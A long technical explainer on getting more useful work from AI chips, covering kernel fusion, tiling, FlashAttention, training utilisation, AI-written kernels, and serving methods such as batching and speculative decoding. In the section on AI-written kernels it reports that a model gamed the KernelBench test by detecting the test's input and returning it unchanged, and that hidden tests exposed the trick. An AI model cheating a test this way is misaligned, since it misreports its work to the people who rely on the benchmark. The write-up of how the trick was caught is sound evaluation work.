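FLOP per byte is the amount of arithmetic a kernel does for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. An H100 can do 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and its memory moves 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a kernel must do at least about 295 FLOP per byte to reach the chip's peak speed.

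Adding two arrays of 16-bit numbers involves far too little arithmetic per byte to keep the chip busy. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so it moves 6 bytes for a single FLOP. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP but needs to move only about 6n² bytes. That is n/3 FLOP per byte, so only large matrices can keep the chip busy.

| Work on an H100 at 16 bits | FLOP per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
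|---|---|---|
| Adding two arrays | 0.17 | 0.06% |
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 0.3% |
| Multiplying 300 × 300 matrices | 100 | 34% |
| Multiplying 3,000 × 3,000 matrices | 1,000 | 100% |

### Fusing and tiling

Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, so intermediate results stay on the chip. Suppose a model adds a constant to a billion 16-bit numbers, applies a simple function to them and then rescales them. Three separate kernels each read 2 gigabytes and write 2 gigabytes, which takes 3.6 milliseconds in total on an H100. A fused kernel does the same arithmetic but reads the numbers once and writes the results once, which takes 1.2 milliseconds.

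Tiling reduces memory traffic in matrix multiplication, as fusion does in chains of simple steps. The kernel divides the output into blocks, loads the rows and columns needed for one block into small, fast memories beside the arithmetic units, and uses each number many times before discarding it. With blocks of 128 by 256 numbers, the kernel performs about 85 FLOP per byte loaded, compared with half a FLOP if it calculated every output number separately.

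Neighbouring blocks share many inputs, which the H100 can keep in a 50-megabyte cache that delivers 12 terabytes a second. Reaching peak speed would take 295 FLOP per byte if every input came from main memory, but it takes only 82 from this cache, so 85 is enough. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that well-tuned matrix kernels reach 80–90% of the H100's peak.

### FlashAttention

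Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from the others. It compares every token with every other token to get a table of scores, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and uses them to average information from the tokens. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

For a text of 32,768 tokens, one attention head's table of scores has about 1.1 billion entries, or 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits. Standard attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back. This moves 8.6 gigabytes and takes about 2.6 milliseconds on an H100. If each head represents a token by 128 numbers, the matrix arithmetic would take less than 0.6 milliseconds at peak speed.

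FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never writes the table to main memory. It combines tiling with fusion. The kernel loads a block of tokens, calculates their scores, applies the softmax and adds to the output before moving to the next block. The inputs and outputs take up only 34 megabytes.

Softmax divides by a total over the whole row, but the kernel processes only part of the row at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and total for each row. If the first scores are 2 and 1, the maximum is 2 and the total is e^0 + e^−1, or 1.37. If the next score is 3, the kernel multiplies the old total by e^−1 to fit the new maximum and adds 1, which gives 1.50. Calculating all three at once gives the same total. The method is exact apart from rounding, so it is a pure system gain. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the first version's speedup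 at 2–3× over standard attention in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI.

| Version | Main change | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Keeps the table of scores out of main memory | 2–3× as fast as standard attention |
| FlashAttention-2 | Divides long texts among more parts of the chip | 35% of peak on an H100 |
| FlashAttention-3 | Does softmax and matrix arithmetic at the same time | 75% of peak on an H100 |
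| FlashAttention-4 | Spreads the softmax over more kinds of arithmetic unit | 71% of peak on a B200 |

Once memory traffic no longer limited attention's speed, the softmax became the bottleneck. It requires exponentials, and an H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion a second. With 128 numbers per token, attention needs one exponential for every 512 FLOP of matrix arithmetic, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix work. A kernel that did the two in turn could reach at most two-thirds of the peak. Version 3 computes the softmax for one group of tokens while it multiplies matrices for another. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s.

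The B200's matrix units are more than twice as fast as the H100's, but its exponential units are no faster per clock cycle. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculate that the exponentials now take as long as the matrix work. Their kernel estimates some of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, and it skips most of the rescaling when the running maximum changes little. It reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, up to 1.3 times the speed of cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's kernel library. The developers report on their web page that Nvidia has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

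Gains are getting smaller. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. But it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token could draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models.

### Overlapping communication with arithmetic

Chips in a large training run have to exchange data, so good kernels on each chip are not enough. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. DeepSeek spread the model's experts across groups of eight servers, and communication took about as long as arithmetic, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

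DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, hides most of the communication behind arithmetic:

1. The software divides each batch of text into small pieces and passes them through 16 groups of layers, each on different chips.
2. On each chip, it pairs one piece on its way forward through the model with another on its way back.
3. It splits the work on each piece into attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' arithmetic and returning the results.
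4. While one piece's tokens are travelling, the chip does arithmetic for the other piece.

Pieces also enter from both ends of the chain of layers, which shortens the wait at the start and end of each batch. But each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters and use 20 of its 132 processor cores to handle messages instead of the model's arithmetic.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that chips still spend 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, or about 10%, waiting for work from other layers. MFU was 43.7% counting every pair of tokens in the attention table, and 38.9% counting only the pairs that the model uses. Both figures are relative to the chips' 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic at 8 bits. Against the 8-bit peak, they would be half as large.

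### How much of the peak do training runs reach?

Reported MFU has not risen steadily. Google's 2022 PaLM paper reported 46% for PaLM and estimated 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model whose main training phase averaged 21% and peaked at 31%.

| Model | Design | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Dense | 21% |
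| PaLM (2022) | Dense | 46% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Dense | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Mixture of experts | 39–44% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Mixture of experts | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | Mixture of experts | 18% |

At the rate of 1.1× a year that Epoch AI estimated from its 22 models, MFU would take about seven years to double.

The move to mixture-of-experts models helps explain the recent low figures. When an expert handles few tokens at a time, the chip reads all of that expert's weights but does little arithmetic with them. At 16 bits, a weight matrix gives roughly one FLOP per byte for each token that uses it, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens per expert before its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. More experts also mean more messages and more small kernels.

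A developer may accept a lower MFU if the model learns more from each operation, but the comparison should include both effects. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides each model's FLOP by MFU and goodput to get the hardware compute it uses. In one set of training runs on 64 GPUs, a sparser design with 5.6 billion active parameters did better per FLOP than one with more active parameters, up to about 10^22 FLOP. The sparser design lost that advantage once the comparison included MFU.

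The later stages of training often use chips less efficiently. EngGPT2's MFU was about 8% in mid-training, which uses more specialised data, and below 10% in post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour. Better software could help these stages more than the main phase.

Better kernels and scheduling can speed up a run that already reaches 40% of peak speed by at most 2.5×. The practical limit is lower because even the best matrix kernels reach only 80–90% of peak. If every operation ran that efficiently and nothing else took any time, the gain would be 2.0–2.25×. A run at 18% of peak could in theory gain up to 5.6×, although part of its shortfall may come from a model design that the developer wants to keep.

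Training can appear to exceed this limit when its speed is compared with the peak for a different number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports the speed of 4-bit training as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. A B200 is rated four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so this percentage could in principle exceed 100%. The extra speed would come from the chip and the format, not from better kernels.

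### Why a new chip or format resets progress

Kernels are tuned to the balance between the parts of one chip, and each generation changes that balance. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists a GB200 at 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 8 × 10^12 bytes a second. A kernel must therefore do 1,250 FLOP per byte moved to keep the arithmetic units busy, over four times the H100's threshold at 16 bits. Using 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16 doubles or quadruples the FLOP per byte of a given multiplication, but a kernel that also moves 16-bit or 32-bit results gains less.

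Old kernels may not run on a new chip. FlashAttention-3, the best open attention kernel for Nvidia's H100, did not work on the next generation, Blackwell. PyTorch's developers explain that Nvidia had replaced the matrix instructions the kernel used with new ones that take data from a different memory. Programmers had to redesign the kernel for the new chips.

New models cause similar delays. AMD's MI355X could serve Kimi K3 for short requests the day the model was released, but Quilici and colleagues found the standard open-source software unusable for long coding sessions on that chip in the first week.

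Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows how the training bottleneck changes with the hardware. When the company's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, sending tokens between servers would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software, so they concentrated on hiding communication. On GB200 racks, fast links largely solved that problem. The bottleneck became the host processor, which tells the GPU which kernel to run next and couldn't issue instructions fast enough, so the engineers fused kernels and recorded long sequences of instructions that the GPU could replay without waiting.

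Their benchmarks also separate the effect of a new chip from that of a new number format. Each percentage below is the measured speed divided by the chip's rated peak speed for the format in use.

| Model | Chip | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% |
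| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 21% |

After much tuning, the GB200 reached nearly as large a share of its 16-bit peak speed as the H100 did of its own. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubled the peak but raised actual speed by only 22%, so utilisation fell by more than a third. The test conditions were also favourable, because the engineers forced the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which real training does only approximately.

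### Why a faster kernel barely speeds up a run

Amdahl's law explains that 22%. If a part of the work takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)**

In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would therefore make the Llama run about 1.54 times as fast and the DeepSeek run at most 1.33 times as fast. Even if matrix multiplication took no time at all, the Llama run would be about 3.3 times as fast and the DeepSeek run at most twice as fast.

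Each speedup of matrix multiplication also reduces the benefit of the next. After the first doubling in the Llama example, matrix multiplication takes 54% of the shorter running time, so doubling its speed again gives an overall speedup of only 1.37×. Engineers then have to speed up the many small operations that make up the rest.

A faster attention kernel saves more time when sequences are longer. In an 8-billion-parameter model that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* describes, attention between tokens accounts for 22% of the counted FLOP when each sequence has 8,192 tokens. By the same count, the share is 82% at 131,072 tokens. If time were proportional to FLOP, a 10% faster attention kernel would speed up the model by 2% at the shorter length and 8% at the longer one.

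### Kernels written by AI

AI systems are well suited to optimising kernels because a computer can check whether a new version gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix kernel for its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%.

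AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. According to Google Cloud, it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. VentureBeat explains that this capacity comes from machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while others remain free, rather than from kernels.

KernelBench, a public test from 2025, has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. An AI model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster kernel that gives the same results. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models at first matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the problems.

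By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to achieve an average speedup of 1.43× over PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in that figure. The first was a slow baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplied 32-bit matrices without the GPU's tensor cores. One line of code switches them on, which can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast with little loss of accuracy. An AI model could therefore get an impressive speedup just by using them.

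The second fault was that models could cheat. The test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1. One of the operations, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test by the shape of its input and returned the input unchanged. It passed, with a recorded speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The last of these exposes the ReLU trick because the correct output for negative inputs is zero.

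With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88×, or 12% slower than PyTorch, and the other six models did worse. On short chains of operations, the better baseline cut the result from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 65% of those chains, so a developer who kept the faster program each time would still gain speed. But over a quarter of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch's, which could make them unusable in a large model.

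In this test the models had five attempts at each problem but couldn't run their code and revise it. Agents can, and their results are much stronger. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 seven days to improve attention on a B200. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The best version reached 1,668 TFLOP/s and beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% and a recent version of cuDNN by up to 3.5%.

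These baselines are hard to beat, since experts had spent months on each. The agent's kernel scored zero if its output didn't match a reference, and the researchers used FlashAttention-4's own timing program and averaged ten runs. But when tokens could draw on the whole text, the kernel was no faster than either baseline on shorter texts, within measurement error. The agent could also read FlashAttention-4's source code, so it built on the experts' work during its seven days. It achieved its largest gain, a speedup of up to 4.1 times, on a less heavily tuned kernel for another kind of attention.

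Even the 10.5% gain would, by itself, speed up training only slightly. The kernel covers only the forward pass, and the backward pass needs about 2.5 times as much matrix arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter model above, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, forward attention would take about 6% of the training time, so the new kernel would save about 0.6% of the total. The benefit would be larger for a server that processes long documents.

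A better way to test AI-written kernels is to run them in a complete model. *LLM4LLM* (2026) adds each candidate to the model's real code and accepts it only if the model still gives correct results and runs faster from start to finish. A kernel can't pass by using special-cased code for a test input, and a speedup on a minor operation counts only as much as it reduces the model's total running time.

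AI may bring larger gains by shortening the time new chips spend running badly tuned software. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cuts kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Suppose a new chip runs at 30% MFU until engineers have tuned its software and at 40% afterwards. If tuning takes one month instead of six, the chip does 12% more useful work in its first year, but only about 4% more over three years. The first-year figure matters more when the stock of chips is growing so fast that many are less than a year old.

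## How do serving methods get more tokens from the same chips?

A faster kernel shortens one operation, but a server's output also depends on how many users share each operation and how much work the server repeats, both of which serving software controls. The software's effect is easiest to see in Epoch AI's May 2026 model of a single rack.

The rack is a GB200 NVL72, whose 72 chips can together do 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second. They have 13.4 terabytes of memory and can read 576 terabytes a second from it. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

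### The time for one request

In prefill, the rack processes all the input tokens in parallel. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 8,000 tokens take 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds at full speed, and attention raises the time to about 1 millisecond. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, but one reading serves a whole batch of prompts.

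In decode, the rack produces one token per user at each step and has to read the weights again every time. Over 1,000 steps, these reads take 868 milliseconds in total, whether the rack serves 100 users or many more. With fewer than about 100 users, some experts have no tokens to process, so the rack can skip them and save a little time. Each user also has a KV cache of about 35 kilobytes per token, or 300 megabytes at the average length of 8,500 tokens. Reading one user's cache 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds.

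| Stage | Arithmetic | Reading memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms for the whole batch |
| Decode | 0.3–0.5 ms per user | 868 ms for the whole batch, plus 0.5 ms per user |

### Batching

Suppose B users send requests together. The memory needs 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for the whole batch and the arithmetic units need 1.5B. If both can work at the same time, the batch takes as long as the slower of the two:

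**output tokens per second = 1,000,000 × B ÷ max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)**

| Users | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 874 ms | 15 ms | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1,304 ms | 1,305 ms | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | 667,000 | 333 |
| 19,000 | 10,369 ms | 28,500 ms | 667,000 | 35 |

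Serving 870 users at once instead of 10 raises total output about 58-fold and slows each user's output by a third. At 870 users, the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Adding more users then doesn't raise total output, so each doubling of users halves everyone's speed. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users accept.

The crossover at 870 users depends on a figure that Epoch AI gives inconsistently. It first calculates that the arithmetic for decode takes 0.3 milliseconds per user, which its formulas support, but it uses 0.5 when it adds up the stages. With 0.3, the crossover moves to about 1,090 users and the maximum rises to 770,000 tokens a second.

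The formula also assumes that all requests start and finish together, but answers vary widely in length. When Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one answer in a hundred had more than 8,600 tokens, over 20 times the median. If a server waited for the longest answer in a batch of a hundred, the place given to the median answer would be in use only about 5% of the time.

Continuous batching avoids this by checking for finished answers after every step and giving their places to waiting requests. Yu and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with a system called Orca, and measured up to 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer software at the same latency. The gain is much smaller when all answers have similar lengths.

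### Fitting more users into memory

A large batch needs room for every user's KV cache. Early serving software reserved an unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest text it might reach. With Kimi K2.6, which accepts up to 256,000 tokens, this would mean reserving 9 gigabytes for a request that needs about 0.3.

A full rack could absorb that waste, but a smaller system could not. Eight of the same chips have about 1 terabyte of memory left after loading the weights, enough for 110 reservations of 9 gigabytes. Scaling the formula above down to eight chips gives a total of about 13,000 tokens a second for 110 users and 74,000 for 870 users.

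Paged memory solves the problem by dividing the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, with a table of their locations. The server adds a block only when a text has filled its existing ones. The attention kernel that DeepSeek (2025) released uses blocks of 64 tokens, so a request wastes the space of at most 63 tokens, or about 2 megabytes for Kimi K2.6. Kwon and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with the serving program vLLM. They found that earlier systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens, and that vLLM delivered two to four times the throughput of those systems at the same latency.

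### Reusing shared prefixes

Many requests begin with the same text. A chatbot puts the same instructions before every question, and an agent resends its whole history at each turn. If the server keeps the KV cache for this shared beginning, or prefix, it only has to process what follows. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because each cache entry depends on all the tokens before it.

Prefix reuse reduces the arithmetic in prefill. If it halves the prefill work in the Kimi example, the arithmetic per user falls from 1.5 to 1.0 milliseconds and maximum throughput rises from 667,000 to 1 million tokens a second. Reaching that maximum takes about 1,740 users instead of 870, because decode still must read each user's whole cache at every step.

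Agents can reuse most of their input. In *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, most models, including several versions of Claude, read more than 90% of their input tokens from cache. The share was only 55% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The server also has to send each request to the chips that hold its cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a MiniMax M3 test in which four groups of chips each kept a private cache. Sessions often returned to the wrong group, which then had to process up to 300,000 tokens again. The server found 28.8% of the input in its cache, although it could have found 96%.

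### Combining or separating the two stages

A simple server alternates between prefill and decode. For 870 users, prefill would take 870 milliseconds and decode 1,303, for a total of 2,173. The memory is almost idle during prefill, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time during decode.

Chunked prefill splits new prompts into pieces and processes one piece alongside each decode step, so the arithmetic units work on a prompt while the memory delivers weights and caches. The batching formula already assumes this overlap. At 870 users, chunked prefill cuts the time to 1,305 milliseconds, a gain of 1.67×. At 100 users the gain is only 11%, because there is little prefill to overlap. Epoch AI notes that attention does not combine as neatly as the other layers, so long prompts benefit less. In a 2024 paper, Agrawal and colleagues measured a 2.6× gain over vLLM for a system called Sarathi-Serve,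 running a 7-billion-parameter model at a fixed latency limit.

New prompts can still delay answers already in progress. Quilici and colleagues report that output throughput in SGLang, another open-source serving program, rose 141% on one test after its developers forced some decode steps between pieces of prefill. The longest gaps between tokens almost disappeared, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

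The alternative is disaggregation, which runs prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machines send each finished KV cache to the decode machines over the network. In the idealised Kimi model, disaggregation can't beat chunked prefill, because the prefill machines leave their memory bandwidth idle and the decode machines their arithmetic units. In practice, it keeps long prompts from interrupting other users' answers and lets engineers tune each group of machines for its own stage. DistServe, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as earlier systems within set latency limits.

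SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, run disaggregated systems in production. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) concludes that no single configuration serves short prompts, long contexts and heavy traffic well, and recommends different ones for each. On AMD's MI355X, Quilici and colleagues found that disaggregation performed slightly better than an ordinary server at high throughput but worse when users needed fast answers.

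Moving caches between machines can also introduce errors that a speed test would miss. In one SGLang test with a shared prefix of 127,500 tokens, parts of the cache were in the wrong positions, and the model answered only 2 of 128 questions correctly. After a fix, it answered all 128 correctly.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves memory reads by having the large model check all of a small draft model's proposed tokens in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that the server accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where q is the probability the draft model gave it and p is the probability the large model gives it. For example, if the draft model rated a token at 80% and the large model rates it at 60%, the server accepts it three times out of four. When the server rejects a token, it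 also discards every later token in the draft, and the large model supplies a replacement for the rejected one.

**time per token = (drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained**

Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding speeds up decode by about 3× for a batch of fixed size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the gain over a whole request is about 1.6× to 2×.

The benefit of checking several tokens per pass depends on how busy the arithmetic units are. If the Kimi rack checks six tokens per user in each pass and keeps three, it needs a third as many passes but does twice as much arithmetic in decode. The table assumes chunked prefill throughout.

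| Users | Time without speculative decoding | Time with it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 307 ms | 3.0× |
| 300 | 1,019 ms | 600 ms | 1.7× |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,740 ms | 0.75× |

With 870 users, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity, so checking tokens that it then discards makes everyone slower.

In production, DeepSeek used to draft only one token at a time, because longer drafts of fixed length reduced throughput when traffic was heavy. Its replacement, DSpark, proposes up to five tokens and estimates the chance that each will be kept, which requires all the tokens before it to be accepted too. If the first two each have a 90% chance of acceptance, the second has an 81% chance of being kept. A scheduler ranks the proposed tokens from all users by these chances and decides how many to check based on how much the extra work would slow the step. The system checks about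 four to six tokens per request under moderate traffic, and fewer as traffic grows.

On live traffic, Cheng and colleagues measured 51% more throughput than with the older method for V4-Flash when each user received 80 tokens a second, and 52% more for V4-Pro at 35 tokens a second. At equal total throughput, users received text 57% to 85% faster. The throughput gain for V4-Flash rises to 661% at 120 tokens a second, but the older method could barely run at that speed, so Cheng and colleagues treat the figure as evidence of a wider range of usable speeds, not as a typical speedup.

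### Why the gains don't multiply

The table shows three of the methods applied to the same 870 requests, assuming that prefix reuse halves the prefill work and that speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third with no rejected tokens.

| Methods | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (prefill, then decode) | 2,173 ms | – |
| Prefix reuse | 1,738 ms | 1.25× |
| Chunked prefill | 1,305 ms | 1.67× |
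| Speculative decoding | 1,305 ms | 1.67× |
| Chunked prefill and prefix reuse | 1,304 ms | 1.67× |
| Chunked prefill and speculative decoding | 1,305 ms | 1.67× |
| All three | 870 ms | 2.5× |

The gains from chunked prefill, prefix reuse and speculative decoding depend on one another, so you can't multiply their separate gains to get a combined 3.5×. With chunked prefill, the memory and the arithmetic units are both busy for about 1,305 milliseconds. Prefix reuse shortens only the arithmetic, and speculative decoding shortens only the memory reads, so adding only one of them doesn't reduce the total time. Adding both cuts it by a third.

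Methods can also be hard to combine in software. Until recently, vLLM could not use speculative decoding together with pipeline parallelism, which B200 servers needed to hold Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues blame this limitation for the servers' poor early results. Some versions of speculative decoding propose a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single one. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains why these versions need changes to work with DeepSeek-V4, which merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. A merged entry is valid only for the exact text that produced it, so the software has to keep each branch's history separate.

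### How well the model fits real systems

Real racks don't reach their rated speeds, so Epoch AI fitted three parameters of its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and every step took an extra 5 milliseconds. The low bandwidth figure includes the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the model doesn't count separately.

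These corrections reduce Epoch AI's estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second (610,000 elsewhere in the article) to 400,000. Epoch AI's calculation is more detailed than the formula above, but the formula gives a similar result, since 65% of 667,000 is about 430,000.

Small batches slow down much more. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds instead of 0.87, and the extra 5-millisecond delay brings the fixed time per step to 7.9 milliseconds. With 100 users and no speculative decoding, output falls from 109,000 tokens a second to about 12,000. The delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens a second. The greater slowdown at small batches helps explain why Epoch AI's uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average but came closer at high throughput.

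A longer fixed time per step also makes it more useful to share each step among many users or to get several tokens from it. With the corrected speeds, the crossover in the simple formula rises from 870 users to several thousand, so speculative decoding keeps helping in much larger batches than the ideal figures imply.

The estimate of 400,000 is an extrapolation, because the largest benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. A similar model in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) came within a factor of two of measured throughput in 12 of 13 cases, with little bias on average. Such models are accurate enough to show which resource limits throughput, but an error of a factor of two is as large as the gain from many of the serving methods.

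### What long agentic contexts change

With longer inputs, arithmetic becomes the limit at fewer users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of input length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI puts that limit at 130 users instead of 870, though the rounded figures above suggest about 200.

Each user's KV cache grows with the length of the context. At 128,000 tokens it takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so reading the caches of 111 users takes as long as reading the weights. Batching saves less at this length because users share the weights but mostly not their caches. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, 16 times as long, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

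Those estimates assume that the chips process every input token afresh, which is rarely necessary for agents. In the 393 coding sessions behind the AgentX benchmark, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The ideal Kimi rack would take about 100 milliseconds to process 142,000 tokens, or less than 10 milliseconds if 95% of them were already in the cache.

Memory capacity then becomes the main problem. A cache for 142,000 tokens takes 5 gigabytes, so the rack can hold about 2,600 such caches. While an agent runs its tools, typically for about four seconds between requests, the server must either keep the session's cache or recompute it afterward.

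Servers can move idle caches to the cheaper memory attached to their host processors. Quilici and colleagues report that, in a test of AMD's serving software, loading a 32,000-token prefix from host memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. With DeepSeek-V4 on vLLM, moving caches to host memory raised output by 82% once they no longer fitted on the GPUs. Servers with more GPU memory rely on host memory less. A B300 server running 384 sessions had 91% of its input already cached in GPU memory. A B200 server, with a third less memory per chip, had 73% cached there even though it ran only 196 sessions, and it loaded almost another 20% from host memory.

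Developers can also train models that store and read less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines compressed and sparse attention. The model merges the cache entries for every few tokens into one, and each new token reads only the most relevant merged entries, plus the unmerged entries for a short window of recent tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a context of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor, V3.2, uses.

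Compression made prefix reuse harder at first. AMD's software found matching prefixes for V4 but discarded over 90% of them because it had not kept the window of recent tokens needed to continue. Saving selected windows raised the share of input read from cache from 5.6% to 96%.

### DeepSeek's production system

In early 2025, DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on servers with eight H800 chips each. It reported an average of 73,700 input tokens a second per prefill server and 14,800 output tokens a second per decode server. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the system handled 608 billion input tokens over 24 hours, 342 billion of them read from cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens.

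These figures are consistent with one another. At the reported speeds, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and its output about 131. Before rounding, they add up to about 227, the average number that DeepSeek said it used. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a decode server served about 700 users at a time.

Prefix reuse also reduced the number of servers needed by roughly a third. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each chip's prefill speed was 9,213 tokens a second with the cached tokens and 4,026 without them. At the lower speed, the same input would have needed about 218 servers, and the whole system about 350.

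Even this system left most of the chips' rated arithmetic capacity unused. V3 has 37 billion active parameters. Not counting attention, decode at 1,850 tokens a second per chip therefore used about 7% of the H800's peak 8-bit throughput, and prefill used about 15%.

Other teams soon came close with open-source software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server in a test on 96 H100s with 2,000-token prompts. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 and 5,700 on servers with H20 chips, which Nvidia made for China. The H20 has only 15% of the H800's 8-bit speed, but its input rate was about half of DeepSeek's, excluding cached tokens. The comparison is rough because prompt lengths and latency targets differed, but it shows that rated FLOP/s can be a poor predictor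 of serving capacity.

DeepSeek and other developers have kept improving their software for later models. PyTorch reports that throughput for DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 chips rose fivefold after the model's launch, at the same speed per user.

DeepSeek designed its newest model in this line around the cost of serving agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose main network has 552 billion parameters, arranged in two halves of 20 layers each. The second half builds its long-range cache from the first half's output, so most input tokens only need to pass through the first half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

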